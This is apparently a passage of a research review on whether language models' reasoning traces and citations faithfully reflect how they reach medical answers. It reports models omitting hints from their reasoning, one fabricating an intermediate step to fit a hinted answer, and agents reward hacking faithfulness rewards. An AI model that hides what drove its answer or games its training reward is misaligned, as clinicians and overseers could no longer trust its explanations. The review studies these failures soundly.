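Xu and colleagues also edited the traces by cutting them in half, deleting a step, changing a number, adding an irrelevant sentence or swapping two steps, and then had the models continue. The median change in accuracy was about zero, and 11 of the 14 models stayed within 1.6 percentage points of their original accuracy.

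This suggests that the models didn't need those particular steps, but they still had the whole question and could work out the answer again. Average accuracy can also hide changes that cancel out, since an edit may correct one answer and spoil another. And some edits were too trivial to matter, like an inserted remark that such problems often appear in undergraduate courses.

Among nine openly available models, asking for step-by-step reasoning instead of a direct answer changed accuracy by a median of −0.4 points, so for most of these questions the written steps weren't necessary. But accuracy fell by 10.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B and by 12.1 for Llama-3.1-8B, which suggests that writing out the steps can change the answer a model chooses.

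Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, found the same effect on real clinical text. They tested 95 models on 87 tasks using health records, case reports and online consultations. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the average scores of 82 models (86.3%). Stronger models lost less, but GPT-4o still lost 3.5 points and DeepSeek-R1 lost 2.1. Scores fell more where the reasoning traces were long and less where they stayed close to the clinical concepts in the input. These results concern accuracy, so they can't show whether any trace faithfully described how the model reached its answer, but they suggest that asking for reasoning can change the answer, often for the worse.

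Xu and colleagues claim only that the trace is "decorative", meaning that it doesn't cause the final answer. This is a weaker claim than saying that the trace misdescribes what caused the answer. A decorative trace could still help a doctor check the answer.

### Exam questions and clinical answers

The studies by Afolabi et al. and Xu et al. both used exam-style questions with fixed options and no retrieved passages. In *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) call the faithfulness of reasoning the weakest part of clinical evaluation. They found only one study that removed parts of a model's clinical reasoning to test their effect, and it too used multiple-choice questions. They also cite evidence that a leading model's results on exam questions only weakly predict its results on real cases.

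Exam questions make it easy for a model to answer without using its written reasoning. The questions are public, so the model may have seen them in training, and a list of options lets it recognise an answer it might not have worked out. The order of the options can also affect accuracy. When Xu and colleagues shuffled them, GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy fell from 77.3% to 38.5%, although the newer models in Afolabi and colleagues' study handled reordered options well.

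A cited clinical answer may depend more on its written reasoning steps. Choosing an apixaban dose, for example, takes several steps that combine a patient's record with the drug label. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discusses evidence that models rely more on written steps when a task is too hard to complete without them, and it recommends testing faithfulness task by task. The 10% and 72.9% figures therefore may not apply to a system that reads guidelines and patient records.

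### Is an incomplete trace unfaithful?

Researchers also disagree about what a hint test measures. Barez and colleagues argue that a trace isn't enough to explain a model's answer unless someone verifies it by other means. They set four conditions for a faithful explanation:

- **Causal relevance:** changing a step can change the conclusion.
- **Causal dependence:** the conclusion really depends on the reasoning given.
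- **Completeness:** the explanation includes every critical cause.
- **Soundness:** the reasoning follows proper standards, such as logic.

Barez and colleagues include soundness because they want explanations that people can use, although they accept that a trace could faithfully record bad reasoning.

In one experiment, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time. For DeepSeek-R1, the figure was about 39%. In another experiment, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem and the hint that the answer was 4. The written reasoning looked like an ordinary calculation, but an analysis of the model's internals showed that the model had worked backwards from 4 and made up an intermediate value to fit.

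The warning matters in medicine because many developers treat reasoning traces as explanations. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on step-by-step reasoning, then checked the medical ones further. In 14 of 35 medical papers, the method or safety argument depended on the trace being a faithful account of the model's reasoning.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) replied to an earlier version of the paper. They argue that a trace that leaves out a hint may be incomplete but still faithful, because a model carries out many calculations at once and any readable account must compress them and omit some influences.

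#### Sampling more traces

If omission is only a matter of compression, some traces should mention the hint when a model has several attempts. Zaman and Srivastava measure this with faithful@k, the chance that at least one of *k* traces mentions it:

faithful@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here *n* is the number of traces that end in the hinted answer, *c* is the number of those that mention the hint, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* traces from *n*. When the hint was a Stanford professor's supposed opinion, Google's small model Gemma 3 reached nearly 90% with 16 traces, while two small Llama models stayed below 50%. Extra traces hardly helped any of the three models when the hint was less obvious, such as a label hidden in the prompt's formatting.

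This is weak reassurance for a doctor, who normally reads one trace. If only 4 of 32 traces mention the hint, faithful@16 is 95%, but a single trace has a one-in-eight chance of mentioning it. Also, only 36% of the mentions reported by the detection software were real, and checking more traces gives it more chances to report a false one. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other tests with a stricter check for mentions and reached the same conclusions, but they don't report doing so for faithful@k.

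#### How a hint can act through the trace

Their stronger evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. Let *P* be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer:

direct effect = *P*(with hint, original trace) − *P*(no hint, original trace)

indirect effect = *P*(no hint, new trace) − *P*(no hint, original trace)

The "new trace" is one that the model wrote after seeing the hint but that doesn't mention it. Suppose a colleague's remark in the record favours 5 mg of apixaban, and the model writes a trace that emphasises the patient's normal creatinine without mentioning the colleague. To measure the indirect effect, a tester deletes the remark, keeps the new trace and checks whether the model is more likely to choose 5 mg than with the original trace.

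With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three question sets, so the traces helped change the answers and didn't only justify them afterward. Zaman and Srivastava found similar effects in several tests of larger models, including Llama-3.3-70B.

A trace can thus have a causal effect on the answer without showing where the answer came from. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all traces are faithful, and Barez and colleagues accept that an incomplete trace can be informative. They differ mainly over how much a trace may omit. Barez and colleagues require it to include every critical cause, and they argue that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is still a dangerous risk.

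In a medical answer, the omission matters whether we call the trace incomplete or unfaithful. If a colleague's remark led the model to answer 5 mg, a doctor needs to know that to catch the error, because the remark may be wrong.

### Reasoning models and retrieved passages

Many current models write a long reasoning trace in a separate thinking section before they answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into the thinking sections of DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models, then let the models continue. The hints influenced the answers, but the models did not report this influence.

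A model may follow an inserted reasoning trace because it defers to any text it receives, so this test doesn't necessarily show that the model relies on its own reasoning steps. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) raises this problem for medical models that interpret images, and it also applies to Han and colleagues' method of inserting flawed reasoning.

Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, come closest to the situation in a RAG system, although their questions are about general knowledge. For each question, they made two versions of the passages, each supporting a different answer, and had a model write a reasoning trace from each version. They then paired the trace from one version with the passages from the other, so that the final answer could follow either the old reasoning or the current evidence.

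The models answered in two ways. In one, they continued directly from the old trace in their thinking section. In the other, they received the question, the old trace and the current passages in a new request, with thinking switched off. The table shows the results on HotpotQA.

| Model | Accuracy gained from the trace: continuing | Accuracy gained from the trace: new request | Followed the current passages: continuing | Followed the current passages: new request |
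|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.7 points | 4.7 points | 24.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 5.2 points | 8.3 points | 13.6% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.6 points | 3.7 points | 14.1% | 60.1% |

When the models continued from the old trace, they usually repeated its outdated conclusion, even with the current passages in the prompt. They did so far less often when given a new request. For two of the three models, most of the improvement came from placing the passages last in the new request.

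The accuracy columns show why deleting a trace is a poor test. When the trace agreed with the passages, having it improved accuracy by a similar amount for both ways of answering. Deleting traces alone would therefore have shown little difference between a setup that usually followed the current evidence and one that usually ignored it. Looking only at answers can also miss an effect, because, as *CUE-R* (2026) points out, changing a retrieved passage may alter the trace and leave the answer correct.

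For two Qwen3 models, keeping only the last line of the reasoning trace, which usually contains the conclusion, gave nearly the same accuracy as keeping the whole trace. When Li and colleagues replaced the correct answer in the traces of four Qwen3 models with the title of an irrelevant passage, the models gave that title as their answer in 27.5% to 41.8% of cases. The trace clearly affected the answer, but largely because it already contained the answer, so this effect doesn't show that the earlier steps produced the conclusion.

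The much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro also relied on its trace. Deleting the trace changed 23.9% of its answers, while deleting all the passages changed only 6.9%. The passages may still have strongly influenced the answers, because the model had already used them to write the trace. When the trace and the current passages conflicted, the model followed the passages 58.4% of the time, even though it received them in a new request.

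A hospital could create the same conflict by storing a reasoning trace and reusing it after a drug label changes. A model that continued from an old apixaban trace could well repeat the old dose, even if the prompt included a new weight threshold. In Li and colleagues' tests, telling the model to verify the old trace did not solve the problem, but having it reason again from the current passages corrected most of the conflicts.

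## Can training or system design make answers depend on their evidence?

Rewarding a model only for correct answers didn't clearly make its citations more faithful when Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents. Developers have also tried adding rewards for how the model searches and reasons, or having software control what the model reads and calculate part of the answer. Adjusting the model's internal parts looks less promising so far, because when van Dort and Heuss tried it, citations to irrelevant documents increased along with citations to relevant ones.

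### Rewarding the reasoning steps

In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a question, software scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. If the score depends only on the final answer, a lucky guess gets the same score as a correct answer reached by careful reasoning.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FaithMed*, therefore score every step as well. Clinicians helped to write criteria for five parts of evidence-based medicine: asking a clear question, acquiring evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and assessing the decision. A language model judges each step against the relevant criteria, of which there are 15 in all. The training signal for step *k* is

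*A*(*k*) = *A*(answer) + 0.05 × *A*(step *k*)

*A*(answer) measures how much better the attempt's final answer was than the average for that question. *A*(step *k*) measures how much better step *k* met the criteria than comparable steps did.

On seven sets of medical questions, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights averaged 61.2% after training with the method, compared with 56.5% after training for correct answers alone and 52.5% with search but no further training. Its scores rose from 26.1 to 48.5 for appraising evidence and from 23.3 to 41.4 for applying it.

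These two scores come from judging the steps by the same criteria that training rewarded, so a higher score could mean that the model relies more on its passages or only that it has learned to write about them better. With a smaller model, removing the reward for acquiring, appraising, applying or assessing lowered the score for that part by 8 to 9 points and usually affected the other scores much less. Training evidently taught the model quite specifically to meet the judge's criteria. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may learn to satisfy the criteria and still make unsupported claims.

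In one example of what the training can achieve, a 12-year-old has leprosy with four numb skin patches, and the retrieved text reserves a three-drug treatment for patients with more patches. The trained model used the patch count and chose two drugs, while the untrained model ignored it and chose three. But following the retrieved text isn't always an advantage, because the World Health Organization has recommended all three drugs for both forms of leprosy since 2018.

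Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, reward consistency between neighbouring parts of a trace. Their method, VERITAS, trains a search agent on general-knowledge questions with the reward

*R* = *R*(correct answer) + 0.05 × *R*(retrieved text to reasoning) + 0.02 × *R*(reasoning to answer)

For the second term, a model judges whether the reasoning after a search uses the results properly. For the third, software checks whether the answer appears in the last piece of reasoning. The researchers also measured whether each search followed from the reasoning before it, but left this out of the reward because existing agents already did this well. A model can easily satisfy the third term without any evidence by recalling an answer, writing it in the reasoning and then repeating it.

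Mu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *MedCEG*, compare the trace with a graph of the expected argument. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a rationale for a difficult medical question, and three other models extract links between its concepts. The software keeps links that at least two models found, then discards those that don't lead to the answer. The reward combines three measures:

*R*(reasoning) = λ₁ × concepts covered + λ₂ × links reproduced + λ₃ × links in the longest connected argument

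If the graph has six links and the trace reproduces four, three of which are connected, the second measure is 4/6 and the third is 3/6. The "evidence" in this graph comes from Gemini's rationale, so the reward can't train a model to use retrieved documents. A mistake in the rationale could also train the model to reason wrongly, as Mu and colleagues warn.

Their method raised the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 53.5% to 64.1% on three sets of questions from outside its training data. Most of that gain came from training the model to imitate reasoning that the researchers had prepared from the graphs, which brought accuracy to 61.9% before the graph reward was applied.

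### When the trace improves more than the answers

Rewarding a model for its trace can raise the trace's score without improving the answers. Zhou and colleagues saw this when they varied the timing of the reward for using retrieved text. The table gives averages over seven question sets.

| Training | Reasoning judged to use the retrieved text | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only (Search-R1) | 60.8% | 43.1% |
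| Trace reward phased in later | 69.7% | 44.7% |
| Trace reward from the start | 76.6% | 43.3% |

The agent with the best traces answered barely more questions correctly than the original agent. Zhou and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the agent learned to earn the reward without achieving what the reward was meant to encourage. They avoided the most severe reward hacking by training for correct answers first.

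Even the 69.7% may be too high, because the model that supplied the training reward also produced these scores. Its judgments matched a human's on 91 of 100 examples, but the original agent wrote those examples, before training could reward it for outputs that exploited the judge's mistakes. A better check would be to replace a fact in the retrieved text, as Abbas and colleagues did, and see whether the trained agent's answers change to match more often than the original agent's.

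*MedAgent-R1* (2026) reports a similar pattern in medicine. Increasing the weight of the faithfulness reward from 0 to 0.5 raised the evidence score from 58.7 to 82.6, while accuracy rose only from 74.6% to 75.1%. At a weight of 1, the evidence score reached 86.2, but accuracy fell to 74.1% and the model began to hedge. Better evidence for the same answers would still help a doctor check them. But we would also expect such a small change in accuracy if the training mainly changed how the model presented its answers.

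A model can evidently also match MedCEG's accuracy on MedQA without a good reasoning trace. AlphaMed-8B, which its developers trained for correct answers, reached the same 75.4%. But the models that judged reasoning for Mu and colleagues gave AlphaMed-8B only 0.98 for logical coherence, while MedCEG averaged 8.64 across five qualities.

### Rewarding the search for evidence

Another option is to reward what the model finds instead of what it writes about it. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning*, did this with Deep-DxSearch, which can consult disease guidelines, look for similar patients and search the medical literature. The model earns 0.5 points if it retrieves a patient with the correct diagnosis and loses 0.1 for each such search, up to 0.3. For a literature search, the reward is

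*R*(search) = ∛*f*

where *f* is the share of words that match the correct diagnosis. The cube root gives generous credit for partial matches, so matching one word in eight earns 0.5. A further reward depends on the final diagnosis.

All these rewards depend on the correct diagnosis, and none depends on whether the model found the evidence before it chose an answer. A model that guesses Wilson disease from the symptoms and then searches for "Wilson disease" can receive as much reward as one that discovers the disease through its search. The training could therefore teach a model to look for evidence that confirms its guess.

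Zheng and colleagues tested whether the retrieved material mattered. Removing the patient records lowered accuracy by 5.5 percentage points for common diseases and 4.1 for rare ones. When they added irrelevant documents, Deep-DxSearch stayed about 10 points ahead of a version trained only on final diagnoses. These tests are better evidence that retrieved material affects the answers than ratings of a trace, but they concern whole collections and can't show that a particular record affected a particular diagnosis. The records also come from the same five datasets as most of the test cases, so the system may depend on them less in a new hospital.

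Deep-DxSearch's first diagnosis was correct in 42.2% of common-disease cases, compared with 24.0% for GPT-4o using the same documents. When three physicians diagnosed 150 cases, their average accuracy rose from 45.6% unaided to 69.1% with Deep-DxSearch. This improvement does not show that the system's diagnoses depended on its evidence, because a more accurate assistant would help physicians either way.

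Training can reward an agent without using either its trace or the correct answer if software can calculate what the evidence implies. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) describes agents trained in a simulator that calculates, after each step, how probable every answer is given what the agent has found. Training uses these probabilities to teach the agent when to keep looking and when to answer. The agent also lists the answers it still considers possible, but the reward does not depend on this list, so making it more convincing does not increase the reward.

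Few medical questions allow such a calculation, but the apixaban dosing rule does. Once an agent knows that the patient has nonvalvular atrial fibrillation, is 82 and weighs 58 kg, the rule gives 2.5 mg regardless of the creatinine level. If the agent has found only the diagnosis and the age, both doses remain possible, and a reward function could penalise it for answering too soon.

### Training on patients who differ in one detail

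*MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses rules like this one to write training questions. Language models extract recommendations from guidelines and convert each one into a decision tree, then into a short Python function. The system generates fictional patients, runs the function to get the right answer for each, and turns the results into questions. It also generates counterfactual questions, which ask how the answer would change if one detail were different.

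A counterfactual question about apixaban might describe an 82-year-old who weighs 68 kg, omit the creatinine, and give the dose as 2.5 mg. The model has to infer that the creatinine is at least 1.5 mg/dL, because the patient doesn't meet the weight criterion. It then has to give the dose for the same patient at age 75, which is 5 mg because the patient would meet only the creatinine criterion. The researchers keep only questions in which the change alters the outcome, so a model can't do well by repeating the original answer.

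This training raised a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model's average score on four sets of clinical questions from 53.3% to 58.8%. Giving the original model guideline passages raised it only to 54.1%, and training on the plain text of guidelines lowered it to 48.5%. Two physicians compared MedGuideX's reasoning with GPT-5's in 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly. Excluding ties, they judged MedGuideX more faithful to the evidence in 85% of comparisons.

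The physicians judged the reasoning's plausibility, meaning how well it fitted the case, and the benchmark scores measure whether answers are correct. A direct test of whether answers depend on the retrieved evidence would present pairs of patients who differ in one decisive detail, under guidelines that were not in the training data.

Even a model that passed would rely on the patient's details and a rule stored in its parameters, not on a retrieved passage. If a system then cited the guideline, the citation would be post-rationalized. If the guideline changed, developers would have to rebuild the function and retrain the model.

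The method also leaves out much of what guidelines contain, because Shen and colleagues discard recommendations that don't name a concrete action or can't be written as "if these conditions hold, do this". A recommendation to weigh a patient's preferences against the risk of bleeding would probably be discarded.

### Limiting what the model can read

A designer can restrict the model's evidence without any training. *Reason and Verify* (Khan, Rodriguez and Queudot, 2026) retrieves 20 research abstracts by keyword, then uses a reranker to select the best five. A small Llama model receives only those five, with instructions to divide the question into parts, cite a passage for each part and use no other knowledge. GPT-4o then checks each statement in the explanation. The system correctly answered 89.1% of the yes-or-no questions in BioASQ, a biomedical question set.

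This design prevents any other document in the collection from influencing the answer through the prompt. It can also make perturbation tests easier to interpret. If the selection keeps only one copy of the apixaban rule, deleting that copy removes the rule from the prompt entirely. Software can also skip the model call when it finds no suitable passage, so that the system doesn't answer without evidence.

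But the model can still answer from parametric memory, and the faithfulness score in Khan and colleagues' system wouldn't reliably reveal this. GPT-4o has separate labels for correct conclusions that the cited documents don't support and for correct details from outside the documents, but the score counts both as supported. People checked only four examples.

Selection can also discard evidence needed for the answer, as may have happened in Soni and Demner-Fushman's experiment. If the software kept the label's passage on recurrent clots and dropped the one on atrial fibrillation, even a model that followed its evidence exactly couldn't give a properly supported dose for the apixaban patient.

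### Letting code calculate the dose

The strongest guarantee comes from letting ordinary code produce part of the answer. For nonvalvular atrial fibrillation, the apixaban rule is

*n* = [age ≥ 80] + [weight ≤ 60 kg] + [creatinine ≥ 1.5 mg/dL]

dose = 2.5 mg twice daily if *n* ≥ 2, otherwise 5 mg twice daily

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 if it is false. For the 82-year-old patient, *n* = 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, so the dose is 2.5 mg. If the weight were 68 kg, *n* would be 1 and the code would always return 5 mg. A programmer can confirm this by reading the code, and a printout of the three bracket values accurately explains the result because the code calculated the dose from them.

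The guarantee covers only part of the path from the patient's record to the answer:

| Step | Performed by | Faithful by construction? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the rule for atrial fibrillation | Model | No, it may choose the rule for recurrent clots |
| Extract the age, weight and creatinine | Model or database query | No, it may return an old weight or the wrong unit |
| Count the criteria and determine the dose | Code | Yes |
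| Put the dose in the answer | Model or code | Only if code inserts it |

Extraction errors can be hard to notice because the calculation that follows is correct. Many laboratories report creatinine in micromoles per litre, so 1.1 mg/dL appears as 97. If the code receives 97 without a unit check, it counts the creatinine criterion as met. The 82-year-old who weighs 58 kg would still get the right dose, but one who weighs 75 kg would get half the correct dose.

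*Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026) introduces an agent of this kind for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The agent searches years of hospital records and has four calculators for disease stage and other illnesses. One assigns stage I if the protein β2-microglobulin is below 3.5 mg/L and albumin is at least 3.5 g/dL. Other code resolves conflicts between documents by preferring recent entries, and treatments patients received over those doctors only planned.

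The agent agreed with the experts' reference answers on 80.1% of 469 questions, compared with 75.7% for a RAG system that searched repeatedly. Removing the calculators changed agreement by at most 0.4 points, while removing a library of written instructions for particular clinical tasks lowered it by 3.0 points. The calculators may have had little effect partly because only 90 questions required the agent to apply a rule with several criteria, and some of those concerned eligibility for treatment rather than a score.

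Most of the remaining difficulty lay outside the calculations. The agent agreed with the experts on 86.5% of simple lookups but on only 66.9% of questions with several criteria. Reviewers examined the citations in 96 answers and found that 18 had no support from their sources. In 83% of those, the agent had failed to retrieve a necessary document, and in the rest it had retrieved it but not used it.

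The agent's errors were also more serious than the experts' disagreements. It made errors on 12.2% of questions, while the experts disagreed with each other on 13.6%. But 57.8% of the agent's errors could have changed a clinical decision, compared with 18.8% of the disagreements.

### Deriving a conclusion with a solver

A symbolic solver extends the same idea from a single formula to a set of rules. A model extracts facts from the record, and the solver applies the rules to those facts and lists each rule it used. This list is a faithful explanation of how the solver reached its conclusion, although the model may have extracted the wrong facts.

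The rules can also be too simple. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of reasoning in medical language models, illustrates symbolic reasoning with a patient who has raised pressure inside the skull, blurred vision and nausea. A scan shows no bleeding or swelling, which rules out a haemorrhage, and the final rule suggests an ischaemic stroke, caused by a blocked artery. A solver would derive this correctly from the rules, but the same findings fit idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a condition the rules don't include, which raises the pressure without a visible cause.

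Adding exceptions makes the rules safer but can leave the system unable to answer. For example, a developer could add a rule that the solver must not recommend apixaban until it has excluded triple-positive antiphospholipid syndrome. The solver would then not recommend it for any patient without a test result, and most patients probably don't have one. A doctor would usually prescribe apixaban unless the patient's history suggested the syndrome.

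### Keeping the code tied to the source

Code can also produce an answer that doesn't depend on the document it cites. If a programmer writes the 60 kg threshold into the function, the function will keep applying it even if the FDA revises the label. The system could then cite the new label while calculating the dose from the old rule, as a model answering from memory might.

A developer could instead have a model read the thresholds from the retrieved label each time and pass them to the code. Editing the label would then change the dose, but the model could misread a threshold in any answer. A safer compromise is to extract the rule once for each version of the label, have a pharmacist check it, and block the function when a new version appears. The pharmacist can test the limits with a patient aged exactly 80 who weighs exactly 60 kg. The function should return 2.5 mg, but it would return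 5 mg if the programmer had typed "<" instead of "≤" for weight.

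## What can a clinician catch by checking the sources?

A doctor can confirm the 2.5 mg dose by checking the 82-year-old's details against the apixaban label, whether the model used the label, used a rule learned in training or produced the right dose by chance. If doctors can always check answers this way, patients may not need anyone to find out what the model used.

### The case for judging only the evidence

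Mathematicians accept a proof once they have checked that every step follows, whether its author found it through insight, a long computer search or a lucky mistake. By the same argument, a doctor may accept a model's recommendation if its sources are sound and the conclusion follows from them, however the model arrived at it.

This argument has several strengths. Doctors can't always say how they reached a decision either, and their colleagues judge the reasons they put in the notes. Faithfulness also doesn't make a bad answer better, since a reasoning trace can accurately record a mistake. And checking whether a source supports an answer is much easier than testing whether the model used that source to reach it.

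Unlike a mathematical proof, most medical arguments can be undone by a new fact. A sound argument for giving 2.5 mg of apixaban fails if the doctor learns that the patient has triple-positive antiphospholipid syndrome, even though every source in it is still correct. A doctor therefore has to know that the argument leaves out nothing important, as well as that everything in it is right. How hard that is depends on whether the model looked up a fact, did a calculation or weighed evidence.

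### Looking up a fact and applying a rule

Source checks work best on facts that a passage or record entry either contains or doesn't. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical system from Google. General cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses. One response listed excess muscle strands in the left ventricle as a heart scan finding, although the scan report did not explicitly mention them. A clinician can catch this kind of error by reading the report. When cardiologists oversaw AMIE, they identified most hallucinations, and the combination produced fewer errors overall. However, the cardiologists also counted the hallucinations, so the count may leave out any they missed.

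A doctor who opens the link should also notice if a passage is about recurrent clots instead of atrial fibrillation, or if a claim omits one of the label's criteria. Outdated facts are harder to spot. If a link leads to an old weight for the patient, the doctor will find the newer one only by looking through the rest of the record.

Calculations are most like proofs, because the doctor can check the answer without the model. Once the doctor has confirmed the age, weight and creatinine, the apixaban rule gives one answer, which the doctor can work out in seconds. If anything had pushed the model towards a different dose, the doctor would see that its result was wrong.

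### Weighing evidence

Suppose the question is whether the patient should take an anticoagulant at all, and the record shows two recent falls and a bleeding stomach ulcer. A system could recommend apixaban, citing a guideline on preventing strokes and a trial on bleeding rates, without mentioning the ulcer. Each cited passage would still support the claim beside it.

Arithmetic shows how much one omission can matter. In diagnosis, doctors can combine independent findings by multiplying odds:

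odds after = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂ × …

A likelihood ratio is the probability of a finding in people who have the disease, divided by its probability in people who don't. A patient with a 20% chance of a pulmonary embolism has odds of 0.25. Multiplying those odds by the ratios for two findings, here invented as 3 and 2, raises them to 1.5, or a 60% chance. A negative blood test with a ratio of 0.1 then lowers the odds to 0.15, or a 13% chance. A system that accurately cites the two findings but omits the blood test gives the doctor a well-sourced argument for a 60% chance.

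Errors of this kind may be common in difficult cases. Giving findings the wrong weight was the most frequent cause of DeepRare's failed diagnoses, far more common than factual errors. A doctor can look for omitted evidence by reading the whole record, running a separate search or asking the model for the best case against its own recommendation. But this repeats much of the work the system was supposed to save, and the citations help little.

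#### Influences that the answer doesn't mention

A source check also often won't reveal what decided a close case. Two good cardiologists might disagree about anticoagulants for the patient with the ulcer, so a model could write a sound argument for either choice. If a colleague's remark in the referral letter pushed the model towards apixaban, the doctor would see only accurate sources and a reasonable conclusion. Without the remark, the model might have cited equally accurate sources for the opposite conclusion, and the doctor might have approved that too.

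In Afolabi and colleagues' tests, the hints pointed to wrong answers, so a physician who knew the subject could have caught the error without detecting the hint. When a decision is close, an individual case may contain no error to catch. Someone can then detect the remark's influence only by running the case with and without it, or by noticing over many patients that the system agrees with referral letters suspiciously often.

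#### The next patient

Confirming that one answer is right doesn't guarantee that the model's next answer will be. A model that gets the 82-year-old's dose right by misreading a normal creatinine may get the next patient's dose wrong. The doctor can check that answer too, but this safeguard depends on the doctor checking every answer, however good the model's record is.

A good record is also weaker evidence than it feels. If a system errs with probability *p* on each answer, the chance of *n* independent answers without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

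*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

A doctor who has checked 30 answers and found no errors can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 10%. This applies to later patients only if they resemble the first 30. If those were all over 80 years old and under 60 kg, the checks wouldn't show whether the model is reliable for a younger, heavier patient. Evidence that the model causally uses age and weight could help. If its doses changed correctly when testers moved age and weight across their thresholds, a doctor would have some reason to trust it with a patient unlike the earlier ones.

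### How often do readers check?

Judging the evidence alone protects patients only if someone actually does it. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested how members of the public treat citations. Each of the 303 participants, recruited online in March 2024, asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own choice. The answers were up to three sentences long and had zero, one or five citations, and participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. For some participants, the software replaced the citations with random ones taken from other people's questions.

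Participants trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones. Relevant citations raised trust more than random ones, but five raised it no more than one. None of the citations were used to produce the answers. The software found the relevant ones afterwards by searching Google for the finished text and attaching the top results.

In the study by Ding and colleagues, participants checked citations in only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and 58% of those who saw citations never checked any. Checking meant holding the mouse over the citation number to see a web address, so participants probably read the sources even less often. The extra trust was absent when participants had checked answers with random citations. These answers averaged 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants generally gave lower ratings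 to answers they had checked, but Ding and colleagues can't tell whether checking reduced trust or doubt led people to check.

Doctors responsible for a patient have more reason to check sources than survey participants paid two dollars. In *Physicians' use of a digital tool with information views*, physicians wrote summaries of complex cases using DigiTeam, a program that organises a patient's record and links to the original notes. Across 87 chart reviews, they opened 252 links, an average of 2.9 per review, with averages for individual cases ranging from 0.9 to 5.8. The record of a complex patient contains far more than three facts, so the physicians probably left most links unopened. But they also spent a good deal of time in the clinical notes and may have confirmed facts there without using a link.

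We can split the share of errors that doctors catch into two parts:

share caught = share of errors checked × share noticed when checked

If doctors checked the sources for 10% of wrong claims, they would catch at most 10% of the wrong claims this way, even if they recognized every error they checked. They would do better if they could tell which claims looked doubtful and checked those first, but fluent answers with plausible references make doubtful claims harder to identify.

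Doctors' satisfaction with an answer is a poor substitute for checking its sources. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians evaluated answers that GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and OpenEvidence gave to complex medical dilemmas. Their satisfaction correlated only weakly with objective measures of citation quality. The same caution applies to the neurologists' verifiability ratings for HEG-TKG and to the physicians' and laypeople's ratings in Afolabi and colleagues' study, since neither set of ratings measures how many errors a reader would catch.

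#### The time it takes

Direct measurements of checking time are hard to find, but one trial gives a rough idea. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, researchers randomised 92 physicians to work through five patient-management cases with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and took about 119 seconds longer per case. The extra time would include writing questions and reading replies as well as any checking.

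The apixaban evidence chain has six claims linked to a record or label. If a doctor needed 20 seconds to open and read each source, checking them all would take two minutes for one drug, and many 82-year-olds take several. Difficulty matters as well as time. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to confirm independently. If so, doctors will be most inclined to skip the check when a recommendation weighs many pieces of evidence, which is also when the check is least reliable.

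### What happens when the advice is wrong?

Psychologists call the tendency to accept automated advice too readily automation bias. Researchers have tested it by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) studied 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Each physician worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o's suggestions, which were error-free for one group and included deliberate, clinically significant errors for the other. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of each group consulted the suggestions, and the group given flawed suggestions scored significantly lower. The effect on those who read the flawed advice may be larger than the difference between the groups, because some physicians in each group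 didn't consult the suggestions.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a possible remedy on 72 physicians with AI training. All of them could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light. The rating was the average from three models of different families. Those shown these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

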